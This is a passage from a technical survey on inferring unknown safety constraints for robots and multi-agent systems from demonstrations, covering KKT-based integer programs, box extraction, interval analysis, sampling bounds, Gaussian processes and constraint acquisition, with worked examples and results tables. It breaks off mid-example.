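*Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang, Chiu and Chou, 2025) extended the method to constraints between agents, such as a minimum distance between two robots. The demonstrations are local Nash equilibria, meaning no agent can lower its cost with a small, permitted change to its trajectory while the others keep theirs. The program therefore contains a separate set of KKT conditions for each agent.

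For simulated agents moving in a plane, the solving times were as follows:

| Agents | Unknown radius for each agent | Unknown box for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 s | 0.06 s |
| 4 | not reported | 0.59 s |
| 10 | 0.16 s | 5.37 s |
| 20 | 0.22 s | not reported |
| 30 | 2.87 s | not reported |
| 100 | 6.24 s | not reported |

Each of the 100 unknown radii appears only in its own agent's conditions (derived here), so the program splits into 100 problems with one unknown radius each. An agent's radius can't exceed its smallest recorded distance from any other agent. By complementarity, the constraint can affect the agent's motion only where the distance equals the radius. If the motion can't be explained without the constraint, the radius is that smallest distance. Otherwise, any radius up to that distance fits. Solving each problem therefore doesn't require a search over switches.

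Unknown directions are harder to infer than unknown sizes. For two agents that avoided a four-sided shape, learning both the directions and the positions of the sides took 54.86 seconds. When the directions are unknown, the problem contains products of multipliers and unknown parameters, as it does for the ellipse, so a linear program can solve only a relaxation of it.

Constraint inference can fail if it ignores the other agents' choices. In a test with three quadcopters, Zhang and colleagues also tried the 2020 method on one quadcopter, treating the other two as moving obstacles, and it found no radius that satisfied the conditions. The second quadcopter, whose own radius was 8, stayed 9 units from the third only because the third needed that much room.

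Zhang and colleagues also prove that some parameters can't be recovered from any number of demonstrations. If one agent keeps at least 1 meter away and the other at least 2, they always stay at least 2 meters apart, so the first agent's limit could also be 1.5. The smallest radius in a group therefore can't be determined unless another agent shares it (derived here). The three quadcopters had radii of 6, 8 and 9. Zhang and colleagues report that the method recovered all three exactly, but by their theorem any value below 8 fits the first quadcopter equally well.

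## Sampling and bounding the set of consistent parameters

The methods so far classify one state or one cube at a time. A planner restricted to states known to be safe may find no route to the goal, because these states can be few or scattered. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) therefore compute the consistent set itself and turn it into a belief, a probability distribution over constraints. A planner can then cross undecided states where the risk is low. Two alternatives are to bound the consistent set between unions of small boxes and to draw samples from it.

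### Extracting one box of parameters at a time

The first section's line example shows how the extraction works (the numbers are worked out here). States 2 and 9 are safe, a trajectory through 5 and 7 is unsafe, and the unsafe set is an interval [a, b]. The interval must contain 5 or 7, so the consistent set is a union of two boxes in the plane of a and b:

```
contains 5:   2 < a ≤ 5  and  5 ≤ b < 9     area 12
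contains 7:   2 < a ≤ 7  and  7 ≤ b < 9     area 10
```

The algorithm finds the largest box that lies entirely inside the consistent set. Here, that box has area 12. The algorithm removes it and searches again, finding the remaining box, 5 < a ≤ 7 and 7 ≤ b < 9, which has area 4. After that, no consistent parameters are left, so the algorithm stops.

To find such a box, the solver needs inequalities that hold for every parameter in the box at once. Robust optimization provides them by checking only the worst corner. If the box has center θ and half-widths s, then for a linear inequality with coefficients w:

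```
w · θ′ ≤ c  for every θ′ in the box    is the same as    w · θ + Σ |w_i| s_i ≤ c
```

Different parameters may need different multipliers to satisfy the KKT conditions, but for unions of boxes, one set is enough. This is because the stationarity equation doesn't contain the unknown limits, and complementarity forces a multiplier to zero wherever its limit can vary. The solver maximizes the geometric mean of the half-widths, which ranks boxes in the same order as volume does but is easier to optimize.

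Chou and colleagues prove that if the algorithm stops, its boxes cover every consistent parameter, because it stops only when no consistent parameter is left outside them. They also prove that it stops after finitely many steps if the unsafe set is a union of boxes. The consistent set is then also a finite union of boxes, and extending all their faces divides the parameter space into a finite irregular grid. Each box the algorithm extracts removes at least one whole cell of this grid.

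The second proof appears to need an extra condition (derived here). When a demonstration fixes a limit exactly, as it fixed the speed limit at 30 in the previous section's example, every box of consistent parameters has zero width along that axis and therefore zero volume. Maximizing volume then no longer favors a large box over a single point, so the algorithm could remove points forever. The learner can avoid this by holding such limits fixed and maximizing volume over the others.

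### From boxes to probabilities

Chou and colleagues start with a prior over constraints, delete the constraints that don't fit the data and rescale the rest so that the probabilities sum to 1. With a uniform prior, the probability that a state is unsafe is the share of the consistent set that makes it unsafe. They also describe a more cautious prior that gives each box a weight proportional to its volume. On the line, the two priors give these probabilities (calculated here):

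| State | Unsafe, uniform prior | Unsafe, prior weighted by length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 25% | 36% |
| 5 | 75% | 84% |
| 7 | 63% | 70% |
| 8 | 31% | 40% |

The demonstrations determine which constraints remain possible, but the probability of each constraint also depends on the prior and on the assumption that a demonstration is equally likely under every constraint that makes it locally optimal. This assumption fails if, for example, one constraint leaves the demonstrator two locally optimal routes, another leaves four, and the demonstrator picks among them at random. A route that is locally optimal under both constraints is then twice as likely under the first.

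A state can be unsafe even when the learner gives that zero probability (derived here). Suppose the learner allows two boxes, and two demonstrations both touch an obstacle at height 1. One wide box can explain both contacts, which fixes one limit, but so can two separate boxes, which fixes two. The explanations with two fixed limits form a set of lower dimension, so a uniform belief gives them zero probability, even though one of them may be true.

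Chou and colleagues prove that a plan from their optimization is safe with at least the requested probability if the true constraint is a random draw from the belief. They tested this in 500,000 trials with a simulated quadrotor, drawing the true constraint from the belief each time. Under the belief, 69.1% of trials should have no violation, and the average should be about 0.53 violations (calculated for this report). They observed an average of 0.54. This confirms the computation but can't test the prior, because the true constraints came from it.

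### Thirty parameters in one second, twelve in twenty minutes

The number of parameters was a poor guide to how long extraction took:

| Test | Unknown parameters | Data | Extraction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with a load of unknown weight | 7 | 1 demonstration | 3.3 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a maze with five unknown obstacles | 30 | 5 demonstrations | 1 second |
| Seven-joint arm near a shelf, after a collision | 12 | 2 demonstrations and 1 contact | 20 minutes |
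| Curved constraint in the plane | 4 | 1 demonstration | 30 minutes |

The learner started with a single unknown box, which has six parameters. While following its first plan, the arm bumped into a second object. The contact sensor could detect only that some point on the gripper had touched something, so Chou and colleagues recorded 300 points, at least one of which was unsafe. No single box was consistent with both this and the earlier data, so the learner switched to two boxes.

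Ambiguous evidence of this kind is slow to process because the solver needs many binary variables to represent which points are unsafe. In their appendix, Chou and colleagues report a processing time of 30 minutes for a contact with 300 points. A laser scan with 30,000 points took 1.4 seconds because the scanner shows whether each point is safe.

In the maze, a plan that stayed within the guaranteed-safe region had a cost of 6.29. Planning with the belief, and switching to a prepared alternative when a passage turned out to be blocked, reduced the average cost to 1.28. In the test with the unknown load, the belief-based planner violated the constraint 0.54 times per run on average, compared with 9.10 for a planner that avoided only guaranteed-unsafe states.

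Boxes are inefficient when the consistent set has slanted or curved edges, since covering it exactly may take infinitely many. For these cases Chou and colleagues use zonotopes, shapes made by adding line segments together, such as parallelograms. Computing a zonotope's volume is too hard to include in the optimization, so they maximize the total length of the segments and keep them nearly perpendicular. The proof that extraction stops doesn't cover the zonotope version. The test with the curved constraint used zonotopes and took 30 minutes for four parameters.

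### Enclosing the set with interval analysis

Interval analysis can enclose consistent sets of almost any shape. Jaulin and Walter (1993), in *Guaranteed Nonlinear Parameter Estimation via Interval Computations*, look for all parameters of a model whose predictions match the measurements within known error bounds. This is a consistent set with measurements in place of demonstrations. Their algorithm, SIVIA (set inversion via interval analysis), starts with one large box of parameters and tests it:

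- If every parameter in the box fits the data, the algorithm keeps the box.
- If no parameter in the box fits, it discards the box.
- If the test can't tell, it cuts the box in half and tests both halves, until the boxes reach a minimum size.

On the line, the box with a from 3 to 4 and b from 7.5 to 8 passes, because every such interval contains 5 and 7 and avoids the safe states. The box with a from 4 to 6 and b from 6 to 8 must be split, because it includes [4, 8], which fits, and [6, 6], which doesn't.

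For an inequality f ≤ 0, the test uses the ranges of the variables to calculate a range that is certain to contain every value of f in the box. If the top of this range is at most zero, the whole box satisfies the inequality, and if the bottom is above zero, none of it does. *Interval Constraint Solving for Camera Control and Motion Planning* points out that the calculated range can be much too wide. For example, x² − x is never positive for x between 0 and 1, but subtracting the range of x from the range of x² gives −1 to 1, which is inconclusive. Writing the same formula as x(x − 1) gives −1 to 0, which shows that the whole interval satisfies the inequality.

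The result has an inner part, made of the boxes that fit, and a boundary layer of small boxes that the test couldn't classify. Together they contain the whole consistent set. A learner can therefore guarantee that a state is safe if every constraint in both parts makes it safe (derived here). Checking only the inner part isn't enough, because a constraint in the boundary layer may make the state unsafe.

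Computing time grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Suppose the consistent set has one flat face across the search space, and the algorithm always halves a box's longest side until every side is 1/64 of its original length. The face then passes through 64 boxes with two parameters, about a billion with six and about 2 × 10^52 with thirty (calculated here). *Interval Superposition Arithmetic for Guaranteed Parameter Estimation* (2018) likewise reports that an arbitrarily accurate approximation takes exponential time. Its improved arithmetic reduced the number of iterations but took more total computing time than SIVIA. The 2020 extraction can handle thirty parameters because it exploits faces that are parallel to the axes, which lets one box replace billions.

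Interval methods also have difficulty with "there exists" conditions, such as the KKT conditions, which require suitable multipliers to exist. *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control* (2026) shows a similar difficulty in an example with one extra variable under "for all". When the algorithm split only the main unknown, its precision stalled at about 6%, however small the boxes became, because the extra variable still ranged over an interval of width 1/4. Splitting that variable too gave a nearly exact answer. A demonstration has a multiplier for every face of a box at every time step, so splitting all of them would multiply the already exponential amount of computation.

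### Two kinds of missing sample

Sampling avoids the exponential number of boxes, but whether an incomplete sample is dangerous depends on what the learner samples.

A learner that samples unsafe trajectories can miss some without causing any wrong labels, for the reason given in the grid section. The missed trajectories leave the consistent set too large, which only lowers coverage.

The learner may instead sample constraints from the consistent set and call a state safe if it satisfies every sampled constraint. Because this check omits some consistent constraints, it can enlarge the guaranteed regions but never shrink them. A state it calls safe may violate an omitted constraint and be unsafe.

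### What a thousand agreeing samples prove

The danger has a simple bound when the samples are independent and uniform over the consistent set (derived here). Choose a state k before sampling, and let p be the share of the consistent set that makes k unsafe. Each sample makes k safe with probability 1 − p, so for N samples:

```
chance that all N make k safe  =  (1 − p)^N  ≤  e^(−pN)
e^(−pN) < α   whenever   p > ln(1/α) / N
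```

If all N samples make k safe, the learner can conclude with confidence 1 − α that at most a fraction ln(1/α)/N of the consistent set makes k unsafe. For N = 1,000 and α = 0.01, this is 0.46%. The bound does not depend on the dimension or the number of parameters.

A learner that checks many states is more likely to be wrong about at least one of them. To be 99% confident about a million states at once, it can divide α by a million, which raises the bound to ln(10^8)/1,000, or 1.8%. Chou and colleagues used 100 samples from the belief to plan for the arm. By the same formula, if all 100 samples agree about a single state, up to 4.6% of the consistent set may still disagree.

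Independent samples are easy to draw after the extraction because the boxes don't overlap. The learner picks a box with probability proportional to its volume and then a random point inside it. On the line, it would pick the first box three times out of four.

### Why the bound is no guarantee

The bound limits the share of consistent constraints that make k unsafe to 0.46%, but the true constraint may be one of them. The demonstrations don't make the true constraint a random draw from the consistent set, so a small share doesn't show that k is safe.

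The share also depends on how the learner parameterizes the constraint. Suppose the unsafe set is a ball in six dimensions with a known center, and every radius between 0 and 1 is consistent with the demonstrations. If the learner samples the radius uniformly, 10% of the samples have a radius above 0.9, but if it samples the volume uniformly, 47% do (calculated here).

Even if the true constraint is a random draw, a bound for each state is a weak guarantee for a whole region. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 cells is unsafe and the data don't indicate which. Each cell is unsafe under only 0.1% of the consistent constraints. With 1,000 samples, about 37% of the cells are not unsafe in any sample, so the learner would label them safe. The truly unsafe cell is among them about 37% of the time. An exact check would not label any cell as guaranteed safe.

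For a robot, it is better to check the whole path at once. If every state on the path is safe under all 1,000 sampled parameters, then with 99% confidence, at most 0.46% of the consistent set makes any part of the path unsafe. This bound requires the learner to choose the path before drawing the samples. A planner that uses the samples to find a path will tend to choose one that is unsafe under parameters that weren't sampled, so it needs a fresh set of samples to check the result.

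### When the consistent set is in pieces

A learner with no extraction to draw from can use hit-and-run sampling. In 2019, Chou and colleagues suggested starting the sampler from a single consistent parameter to estimate how likely each undecided state is to be unsafe. They didn't propose it for proving states safe, and the following example shows why it can't.

Add a demonstration through 6 to the line example. The unsafe interval must still contain 5 or 7, but it can't contain both because it would then contain 6. The consistent set splits into two separate pieces:

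```
contains 5:   2 < a ≤ 5  and  5 ≤ b < 6     area 3
contains 7:   6 < a ≤ 7  and  7 ≤ b < 9     area 2
```

Suppose the walk starts in the first piece and follows each random line only until the line leaves that piece. The walk never reaches the second piece, so state 7 is safe under every sample, although it is unsafe under 40% of the consistent set. Drawing more samples doesn't help, and the bound doesn't apply because it requires samples drawn from the whole set.

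The walk can jump between pieces if it searches the whole line, but these jumps become rare as parameters are added. If two balls of radius 1 have centers 10 apart, a random line through the center of one hits the other about once in 16 tries with two parameters, once in 290,000 with six and once in 400 billion with twelve (calculated for this report).

When the demonstrations fix a limit exactly, the consistent set has zero width in that direction, so a random line almost always leaves it immediately. The walk can hold that limit fixed and move along the others, but then it can't reach a piece of the set in which a different limit is fixed.

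Starting several walks helps only if at least one starts in each piece, and the number of pieces is unknown. A consistency check avoids this problem because the solver searches all the pieces for a constraint that makes the state unsafe.

### How long the walk takes

A walk's mixing time is the number of steps it needs before its position is nearly uniformly distributed. Mathematicians have proved increasingly tight upper bounds on the mixing time of hit-and-run for convex sets. Suppose the set contains a ball of radius 1 and fits inside a ball of radius R. *Spectral Gaps of Hit-and-Run and Coordinate Hit-and-Run* (Kook and Vempala, 2026) reports that Lovász and Vempala proved a bound proportional to d²R² for d parameters that holds from any starting point inside the set.

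This bound can't be improved in general, because a long, thin cylinder needs that many steps. Consistent sets can easily have this shape, since demonstrations may confine one limit to a narrow range and barely restrict another. With twelve parameters and R = 100, d²R² is 1.44 million.

Rescaling the parameters so that the set is about equally wide in every direction makes the walk faster. For such sets, the older analysis gave a bound on the number of steps that grows with d³. *Hit-and-run mixing via localization schemes* (Chen and Eldan, 2022) reduced this to nearly d², but its bound also grows with (M/ε)^11, where M measures how concentrated the starting distribution is and ε is the permitted distance from uniform. For M = 2 and ε = 0.1, (M/ε)^11 is about 2 × 10^14.

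Two papers from August 2026 removed this factor. *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk* (Ruizhe Zhang, 2026) replaces it with the cube of a logarithm, which is about 27 in the same example. This result requires a spread-out starting distribution, so it doesn't cover a walk that starts from one known parameter. Kook and Vempala prove a bound of d² log d times a single logarithm, using a different measure of how far the starting distribution is from uniform.

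A walk that has almost mixed works nearly as well as an exact sampler for the agreement bound (derived here). If the walk's distribution differs from uniform by at most ε on any set of constraints, the share that disagrees is at most ln(1/α)/N + ε. The bound requires N independent draws, so the learner has to run a separate walk for each. If each walk needs d² steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, a thousand walks with d = 12 parameters take about 144,000 steps.

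All these bounds assume a convex set, but the set isn't convex even in the simple line example. When the constraints are linear, each way of setting the solver's 0-1 variables gives a convex piece, and a learner could sample each piece separately. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of unsafe trajectories.

### Exact volumes are hard even when queries are easy

The share of constraints that make a state unsafe is a ratio of two volumes, so an exact belief requires exact volumes. Computing these volumes can be very hard even for a single safe box, although answering a query in that case takes only comparisons.

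The following argument, derived here, uses the vertex covers from the grid section, which are the sets of dots that touch every line. Suppose a box of safe states has one axis for each dot. On each axis, the lower limit is known to be 0 and the upper limit is unknown but between 0 and 1. Each line between two dots gives an unsafe trajectory with two states, one for each dot, that are 0.5 on that dot's axis and 0 on all others. At least one of the two dots' upper limits must then be below 0.5.

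A set of limits fits the data exactly when the axes with limits below 0.5 form a vertex cover. With n axes, each choice of which limits are below 0.5 takes up 1/2^n of the volume, so the volume of the consistent set is the number of vertex covers divided by 2^n. For three dots in a row joined by two lines, five of the eight sets of dots are vertex covers, so the volume is 5/8.

An algorithm that computed such volumes quickly could therefore also quickly count vertex covers, the hard problem from the grid section. This also limits the 2020 extraction, because the volumes of separate boxes are easy to add up. Unless there is a fast way to count vertex covers, for some data there must be a great many boxes, or finding each one must take a long time.

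A set's volume is much easier to approximate if the set is convex. The first polynomial-time sampling algorithm, by Dyer, Frieze and Kannan, had a complexity of d^23 (Kook and Vempala). According to Zhang, estimating a volume within a relative error ε now takes roughly d^3.5 + d³/ε² checks of whether a point belongs to the set. For d = 30 parameters and an error of 10%, that is about 2.8 million checks, ignoring constants and logarithms (calculated here). However, the consistent set in the vertex-cover example isn't convex. For a trajectory that involves two axes, the limits (0.4, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.4) both fit, but their midpoint (0.65, 0.65) doesn't.

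## Gaussian processes and chosen demonstrations in high dimensions

Integer programs and extracted boxes need a formula for the constraint, but a tree or a hillside rarely has a convenient one. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) instead represents the constraint by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that the learner updates with data. The learner doesn't have to fix the number of pieces in advance, but it gets probabilities instead of guaranteed regions. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2026) uses the same model to choose which demonstrations to request.

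### What a demonstration contributes

Both papers define state k as safe when g(k) ≤ 0, the opposite sign convention from earlier sections. Wherever the constraint restricts a demonstration, the KKT conditions imply that g is zero and give the direction in which g increases.

A linear program finds these contacts by setting the unknown constraint's multiplier to zero at one recorded state and checking whether stationarity can hold with the known constraints alone. If it can't, the demonstration must touch the unknown constraint at that state. In the earlier speed-limit example, stationarity without a limit would require 2(30 − 50) = 0, which is false, so the driver must be touching a limit at 30.

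A second linear program sets the multiplier to 1 and solves for the gradient. For the driver, the solution is 40, although the true gradient of v − c is 1. The conditions contain only the product of the multiplier and the gradient, so they determine the gradient's direction but not its length.

The first program can miss contacts, such as where a straight path runs along a flat wall. At other contacts, several directions fit, as when a car brakes just before it reaches an obstacle and its dynamics explain part of its motion. Chou and colleagues discard these ambiguous contacts.

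All other demonstrated states show only that g ≤ 0, which a Gaussian process can't take as an exact observation. Chou and colleagues penalize the model during training when it predicts that such a state is unsafe. The penalty discourages this error but can't rule it out, whereas every constraint in a consistent set makes the demonstrated states safe.

### From contacts to probabilities

Let X be the contact states and Y the values and gradients observed there. The updated distribution has this mean and variance at state k:

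```
mean(k)      =  K(k, X) [K(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ Y
variance(k)  =  K(k, k) − K(k, X) [K(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ K(X, k)
```

The kernel K specifies how strongly the constraint's values at two states are correlated, σ² is the noise in the data, and I is the identity matrix. If the data include gradients, K also includes the kernel's derivatives. Most kernels have a length scale, the distance over which the correlation fades.

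For an example worked out here, take a line, the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and no noise. A demonstration touches the constraint at 0, where the gradient is 1, so the unsafe side is on the right. The formulas then reduce to a mean of x·exp(−x²/2) and a variance of 1 − (1 + x²)·exp(−x²):

| State | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability of being safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.03 | 1.00 | 51% |
| −1 | −0.61 | 0.51 | 88% |
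| −0.5 | −0.44 | 0.16 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 49% |

Three units from the contact, the model's predictions are almost uninformative. Without the gradient, the mean would be zero everywhere and the model would give every state a 50% chance of being safe. Eriksson, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling Gaussian Process Regression with Derivatives*, likewise need gradients to reconstruct a surface from points where the function is always zero.

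In place of the guaranteed-safe region, the learner accepts a state when

```
mean(k) + τ · standard deviation(k)  ≤  0
```

With τ = 2, each accepted state is safe with a probability of at least 97.7%, provided the true constraint is a random draw from the assumed Gaussian process. The test accepts −0.5 but rejects −1 and −3. A rejected state isn't necessarily unsafe. To get three regions, a learner can apply the mirror-image test for unsafe states and leave the rest undecided.

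The unknown gradient length affects these probabilities (derived here). If the gradient in the example were 2, the mean would double while the standard deviation stayed the same, and the probability that state −1 is safe would rise from 88% to 99%. Fitting the kernel's vertical scale to the data can cancel a factor that all contacts share, but not differences between contacts.

The probability that a path is safe is the joint probability that all its states are safe. For a path of 30 states, each safe with a probability of 97.7%, this is about 50% if the states are independent and 97.7% if they are always either all safe or all unsafe. The Gaussian process gives the correlations between states, so Chou and colleagues' planner can calculate the joint probability numerically as it extends a path.

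### Boxes and Gaussian processes compared

Chou and colleagues compared their method with the 2020 KKT method for unions of boxes and with a neural network trained on the same contacts. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of states wrongly called safe and the second is the percentage wrongly called unsafe:

| Unknown constraint | Dimensions | Demonstrations | Gaussian process, τ = 0 | Gaussian process, τ = 2 | Boxes | Neural network |
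|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall of a hollow cup | 2 | 4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 3.5 | 22.6 / 5.3 | 52.7 / 0.0 |
| Height limit for a car on hills | 2 | 9 | 1.7 / 0.4 | 0.1 / 64.8 | 5.9 / 0.1 | 15.6 / 0.0 |
| Two boxes, quadrotor | 3 | 24 | 3.2 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 86.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 10.9 / 0.0 |
| Tree, quadrotor | 3 | 25 | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.0 / 31.4 | 14.9 / 0.2 | 23.4 / 0.0 |
| Obstacle for a three-joint arm | 3 | 50 | 1.4 / 0.7 | 0.0 / 70.6 | 17.2 / 0.8 | 15.0 / 0.2 |

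The Gaussian process did best where boxes fit badly. It needed no integer program to search over arrangements of pieces, and the programs that find contacts and check gradients took half a second. The box method timed out on the hills after one hour with 20 boxes, on the tree after two hours with six, and on the arm after six hours with ten. When the obstacle was known to be two boxes, only the box method recovered it exactly.

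The neural network was much larger than the 2019 one, but about a hundred contacts were too few for it to fit the gradients.

Raising τ to 2 almost eliminated the dangerous errors, but it also rejected most of the safe states on the hills. Chou and colleagues note that reducing the uncertainty requires contacts throughout the constraint space, and that plans otherwise stay close to the demonstrations.

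Many of the remaining errors at τ = 0 were inside obstacles, where no demonstration can go. The learned boxes, for instance, were hollow. These errors matter less than they seem to from the error rate, because a continuous path can't reach a hollow interior without crossing the shell (derived here).

The planner was set to a 90% probability of safety. All eleven plans shown, five for the car and six for the tree, satisfied the true constraint. Eleven plans are too few to test the 90% figure, because eleven independent plans that were each 90% safe would all succeed about 31% of the time (calculated here).

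### One round of choosing demonstrations

Contacts are scarce when the learner can't choose the tasks. In the earlier test with a U-shaped obstacle, many paths between random endpoints never came near it. Qiu and colleagues let the learner choose the start and goal, and the demonstrator supplies a locally optimal path between them. A round goes as follows:

1. The learner extracts contacts and gradients from all demonstrations so far and updates the Gaussian process.
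2. It draws several functions from the updated distribution. Each one is the mean plus a random deviation, which tends to be larger where the variance is larger, so the sampled obstacles differ most where data are sparse.
3. For each sampled obstacle, it picks a state on the edge where a contact would be most informative, and steps slightly inside.
4. From there, it looks at directions perpendicular to the gradient and chooses the one in which the sampled obstacle extends farthest. The nearest acceptable states on either side become the start and goal.
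5. The demonstrator connects them, and the new contacts and gradients join the data.

As a made-up example, suppose a sampled obstacle is a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), and the informative state is its top, (0, 1). The learner steps down to (0, 0.9) and follows the horizontal line through that point, which crosses the disc's edge at x = −0.44 and x = 0.44. A start and goal just beyond these points force the path to bend over the top of the disc, where a contact would be informative.

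The learner also chooses a second pair of endpoints along the gradient. In the example, these endpoints lie above and below the disc. Qiu and colleagues add this pair for obstacles whose surface curves inward near the chosen state.

An acceptable endpoint must be safe under the sampled function and have at least a 55% chance of being safe under the Gaussian process, or 30% for one endpoint of the second pair. (The printed inequality uses the probability of being unsafe, which appears to be a sign error.) These low thresholds keep the path close to the obstacle, but some requested endpoints may be unsafe, in which case no valid demonstration exists.

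If the sampled obstacle doesn't exist, the demonstrator may pass straight through its supposed location without touching anything. That path rules out the sample but adds no contact to the training data, so the Gaussian process gets no new values or gradients from it (derived here).

### Chosen against random demonstrations

Qiu and colleagues ran two rounds in most tests and compared the result with randomly sampled demonstrations. Accuracy is the share of random test states that the learner classified correctly:

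| System | Constraint dimensions | Obstacle | Chosen | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 2 | rounded diamond | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle | 2 | two ellipses | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle | 2 | hourglass | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Point with momentum | 2 | rounded diamond | 99.52% | 99.00% |
| Point with momentum | 2 | two ellipses | 99.60% | 98.68% |
| Point with momentum | 2 | hourglass | 99.56% | 96.52% |
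| Point with momentum | 2 | rectangle | 97.62% | 96.92% |
| Point with momentum | 3 | three ellipsoids | 99.14% | 97.24% |
| Quadcopter | 3 | hourglass | 99.19% | 94.23% |
| Seven-joint arm, simulated | 7 | ellipsoid | not reported | not reported |
| Seven-joint arm, hardware | 7 | physical object | not reported | not reported |

Choosing the demonstrations improved accuracy in every test where accuracy was reported. For the unicycle and the hourglass, it cut the error from 5.08% to 0.44%, mostly near the obstacle's boundary. The rectangle was the hardest shape for the active method. In 2021, Chou and colleagues had already seen ripples around a learned box, which occurred because their Gaussian process favors smooth functions and a box's gradient jumps at its edges.

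Qiu and colleagues conclude that their method needs substantially fewer demonstrations. However, they report accuracy by round and don't give the number of demonstrations, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

The evidence is also weakest in high dimensions. The quadcopter's state has 12 dimensions, but its constraint has only three. For the seven-dimensional constraint, Qiu and colleagues show three-dimensional slices with fewer errors than the random baseline, and explain that sampling a seven-dimensional space is difficult. However, random test points estimate an error rate equally well in any dimension, though that rate may not be very informative (derived here). The simulated ellipsoid has half-widths of 150 and 90. If these are degrees and each joint can turn a full circle, the ellipsoid fills only 0.2% of the space, so a learner that labels every state safe would be 99.8% accurate.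 Separate error rates for safe and unsafe states would be more informative.

### Computing cost and the need for data

Each contact in d dimensions supplies one value and d gradient components, so for n contacts the matrix in the formulas has n(d + 1) rows. An exact solution takes time proportional to n³d³. For 100 contacts, the matrix has 300 rows in two dimensions and 700 in six, so solving it takes about 13 times as long in six (calculated here). In a thousand dimensions it has 100,100 rows and takes about 37 million times as long to solve as in two.

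Approximations reduce this computation. *Scaling Gaussian Processes with Derivative Information Using Variational Inference* (2021) replaces the n data points with m representative points and the d dimensions with p directions, so that each training step takes time proportional to m³p³. Huang (2025), in *Scaling Gaussian Process Regression with Full Derivative Observations*, keeps all the gradient components and reduces the computation for prediction to m²nd. Huang used this method to predict forces in molecules with roughly 100 to 1,000 dimensions. The probabilities then come from an approximate model, which adds another source of error.

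As dimension increases, the number of contacts may grow much faster than the computation needed to process each one. Suppose an obstacle's surface is ten length scales across and the learner needs one contact per length scale in every direction. That takes about 10 contacts in two dimensions but 100,000 in six, and storing the exact matrix for six dimensions would take about 4 terabytes (estimated here).

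If the constraint varies in only a few directions, the learner can use the gradients to find them and ignore the others. Eriksson and colleagues reduced a 20-dimensional test function to six directions this way. Their approximate model, trained on 5,000 points, had a relative error of 0.3%, compared with 4.9% for an exact model that could handle only 190 points.

### Confident errors from a wrong kernel

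In the example on the line, state −3 had a 51% chance of being safe with a length scale of 1. With a length scale of 4, the same contact gives a mean of −2.26 and a standard deviation of 0.33 there, so the chance of being unsafe is less than one in 100 billion (calculated here). If there is a second obstacle at −3 that no demonstration has touched, the learner will accept the state at any reasonable τ.

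*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) measured the effect of the same fourfold error in a related problem. Safe Bayesian optimization searches for good settings, such as those of a controller, while trying only settings that a model predicts to be safe. When the length scale was four times too long, the paper reports safety violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 9.43% of runs on the worst test function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the worst function can't have a lower violation rate than the average. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale appeared to matter less.

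Choosing a larger τ doesn't restore a guarantee by itself. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, point out that a Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on its prior, while safety guarantees for control need bounds that hold for a fixed, unknown function. Earlier bounds of this kind were so conservative that practitioners often replaced them with rules of thumb and lost the guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues derived tighter bounds and showed that some errors in the model weaken them only gradually.

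Many of these bounds require an upper limit on the function's norm, a number that measures how sharply the function varies relative to the kernel. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that a limit that is too high makes the learner overcautious, while one that is too low can make it unsafe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that engineers currently have no way to derive the limit from what they typically know about a system.

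Demonstrations can't supply the norm either (derived here). A narrow bump between the contacts can make the norm as large as we like without changing any observed value or gradient. For the same reason, data couldn't limit the number of boxes. *PACSBO* estimates the norm from data, so it doesn't have to be guessed, but no estimate can detect a bump that the data never reach.

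## Lists of candidate constraints in constraint programming

A timetable's constraints are usually separate rules, such as "these two exams can't share a time slot", and a learner can list every such rule that might apply. Because the list is finite, exact guarantees are possible again, even for problems with far more dimensions than a robot arm has.

In constraint programming, a user specifies variables, their possible values and the rules. A solver then searches for an assignment of values to all the variables that satisfies every rule. People often can't write down the rules for something like a timetable, but can recognize a good one. Constraint acquisition learns the rules from assignments that a person has accepted or rejected. It needs no cost function, because the person labels bad examples directly.

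### One formula for all consistent rule sets

A Sudoku player fills a 9 by 9 grid with the numbers 1 to 9 so that no number repeats in any row, column or 3 by 3 block. There are 9^81, or about 2 × 10^77, ways to fill the 81 cells, but only 3,240 pairs of cells. With six possible relations for each pair (=, ≠, <, >, ≤, ≥), the learner has 19,440 candidate rules. Of these, 810 are true, one "≠" for each pair that shares a row, column or block.

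Bessiere, Coletta and colleagues, in *A SAT-Based Version Space Algorithm for Acquiring Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, introduced a system called CONACQ in 2005. It stores every consistent rule set as one Boolean formula, with a variable for each candidate that is true if the rule is real. Each labeled assignment adds a condition:

```
accepted:   every candidate that the assignment breaks is false
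rejected:   at least one candidate that the assignment breaks is real
```

A rule set fits the examples if and only if it satisfies the formula. The 19,440 candidates can form 2^19,440 rule sets, but each example adds at most 19,440 terms to the formula.

### Two examples in a small grid

As an example worked out here, take a 2 by 2 grid with cells a and b in the top row and c and d below them. The values are 1 to 3, and no value may repeat in a row or column. To keep the list short, the only candidates are the six rules that two particular cells must differ, which form 64 possible rule sets. The person accepts the first grid and rejects the second:

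```
accepted   1 2        rejected   1 2
           3 1                   2 2
```

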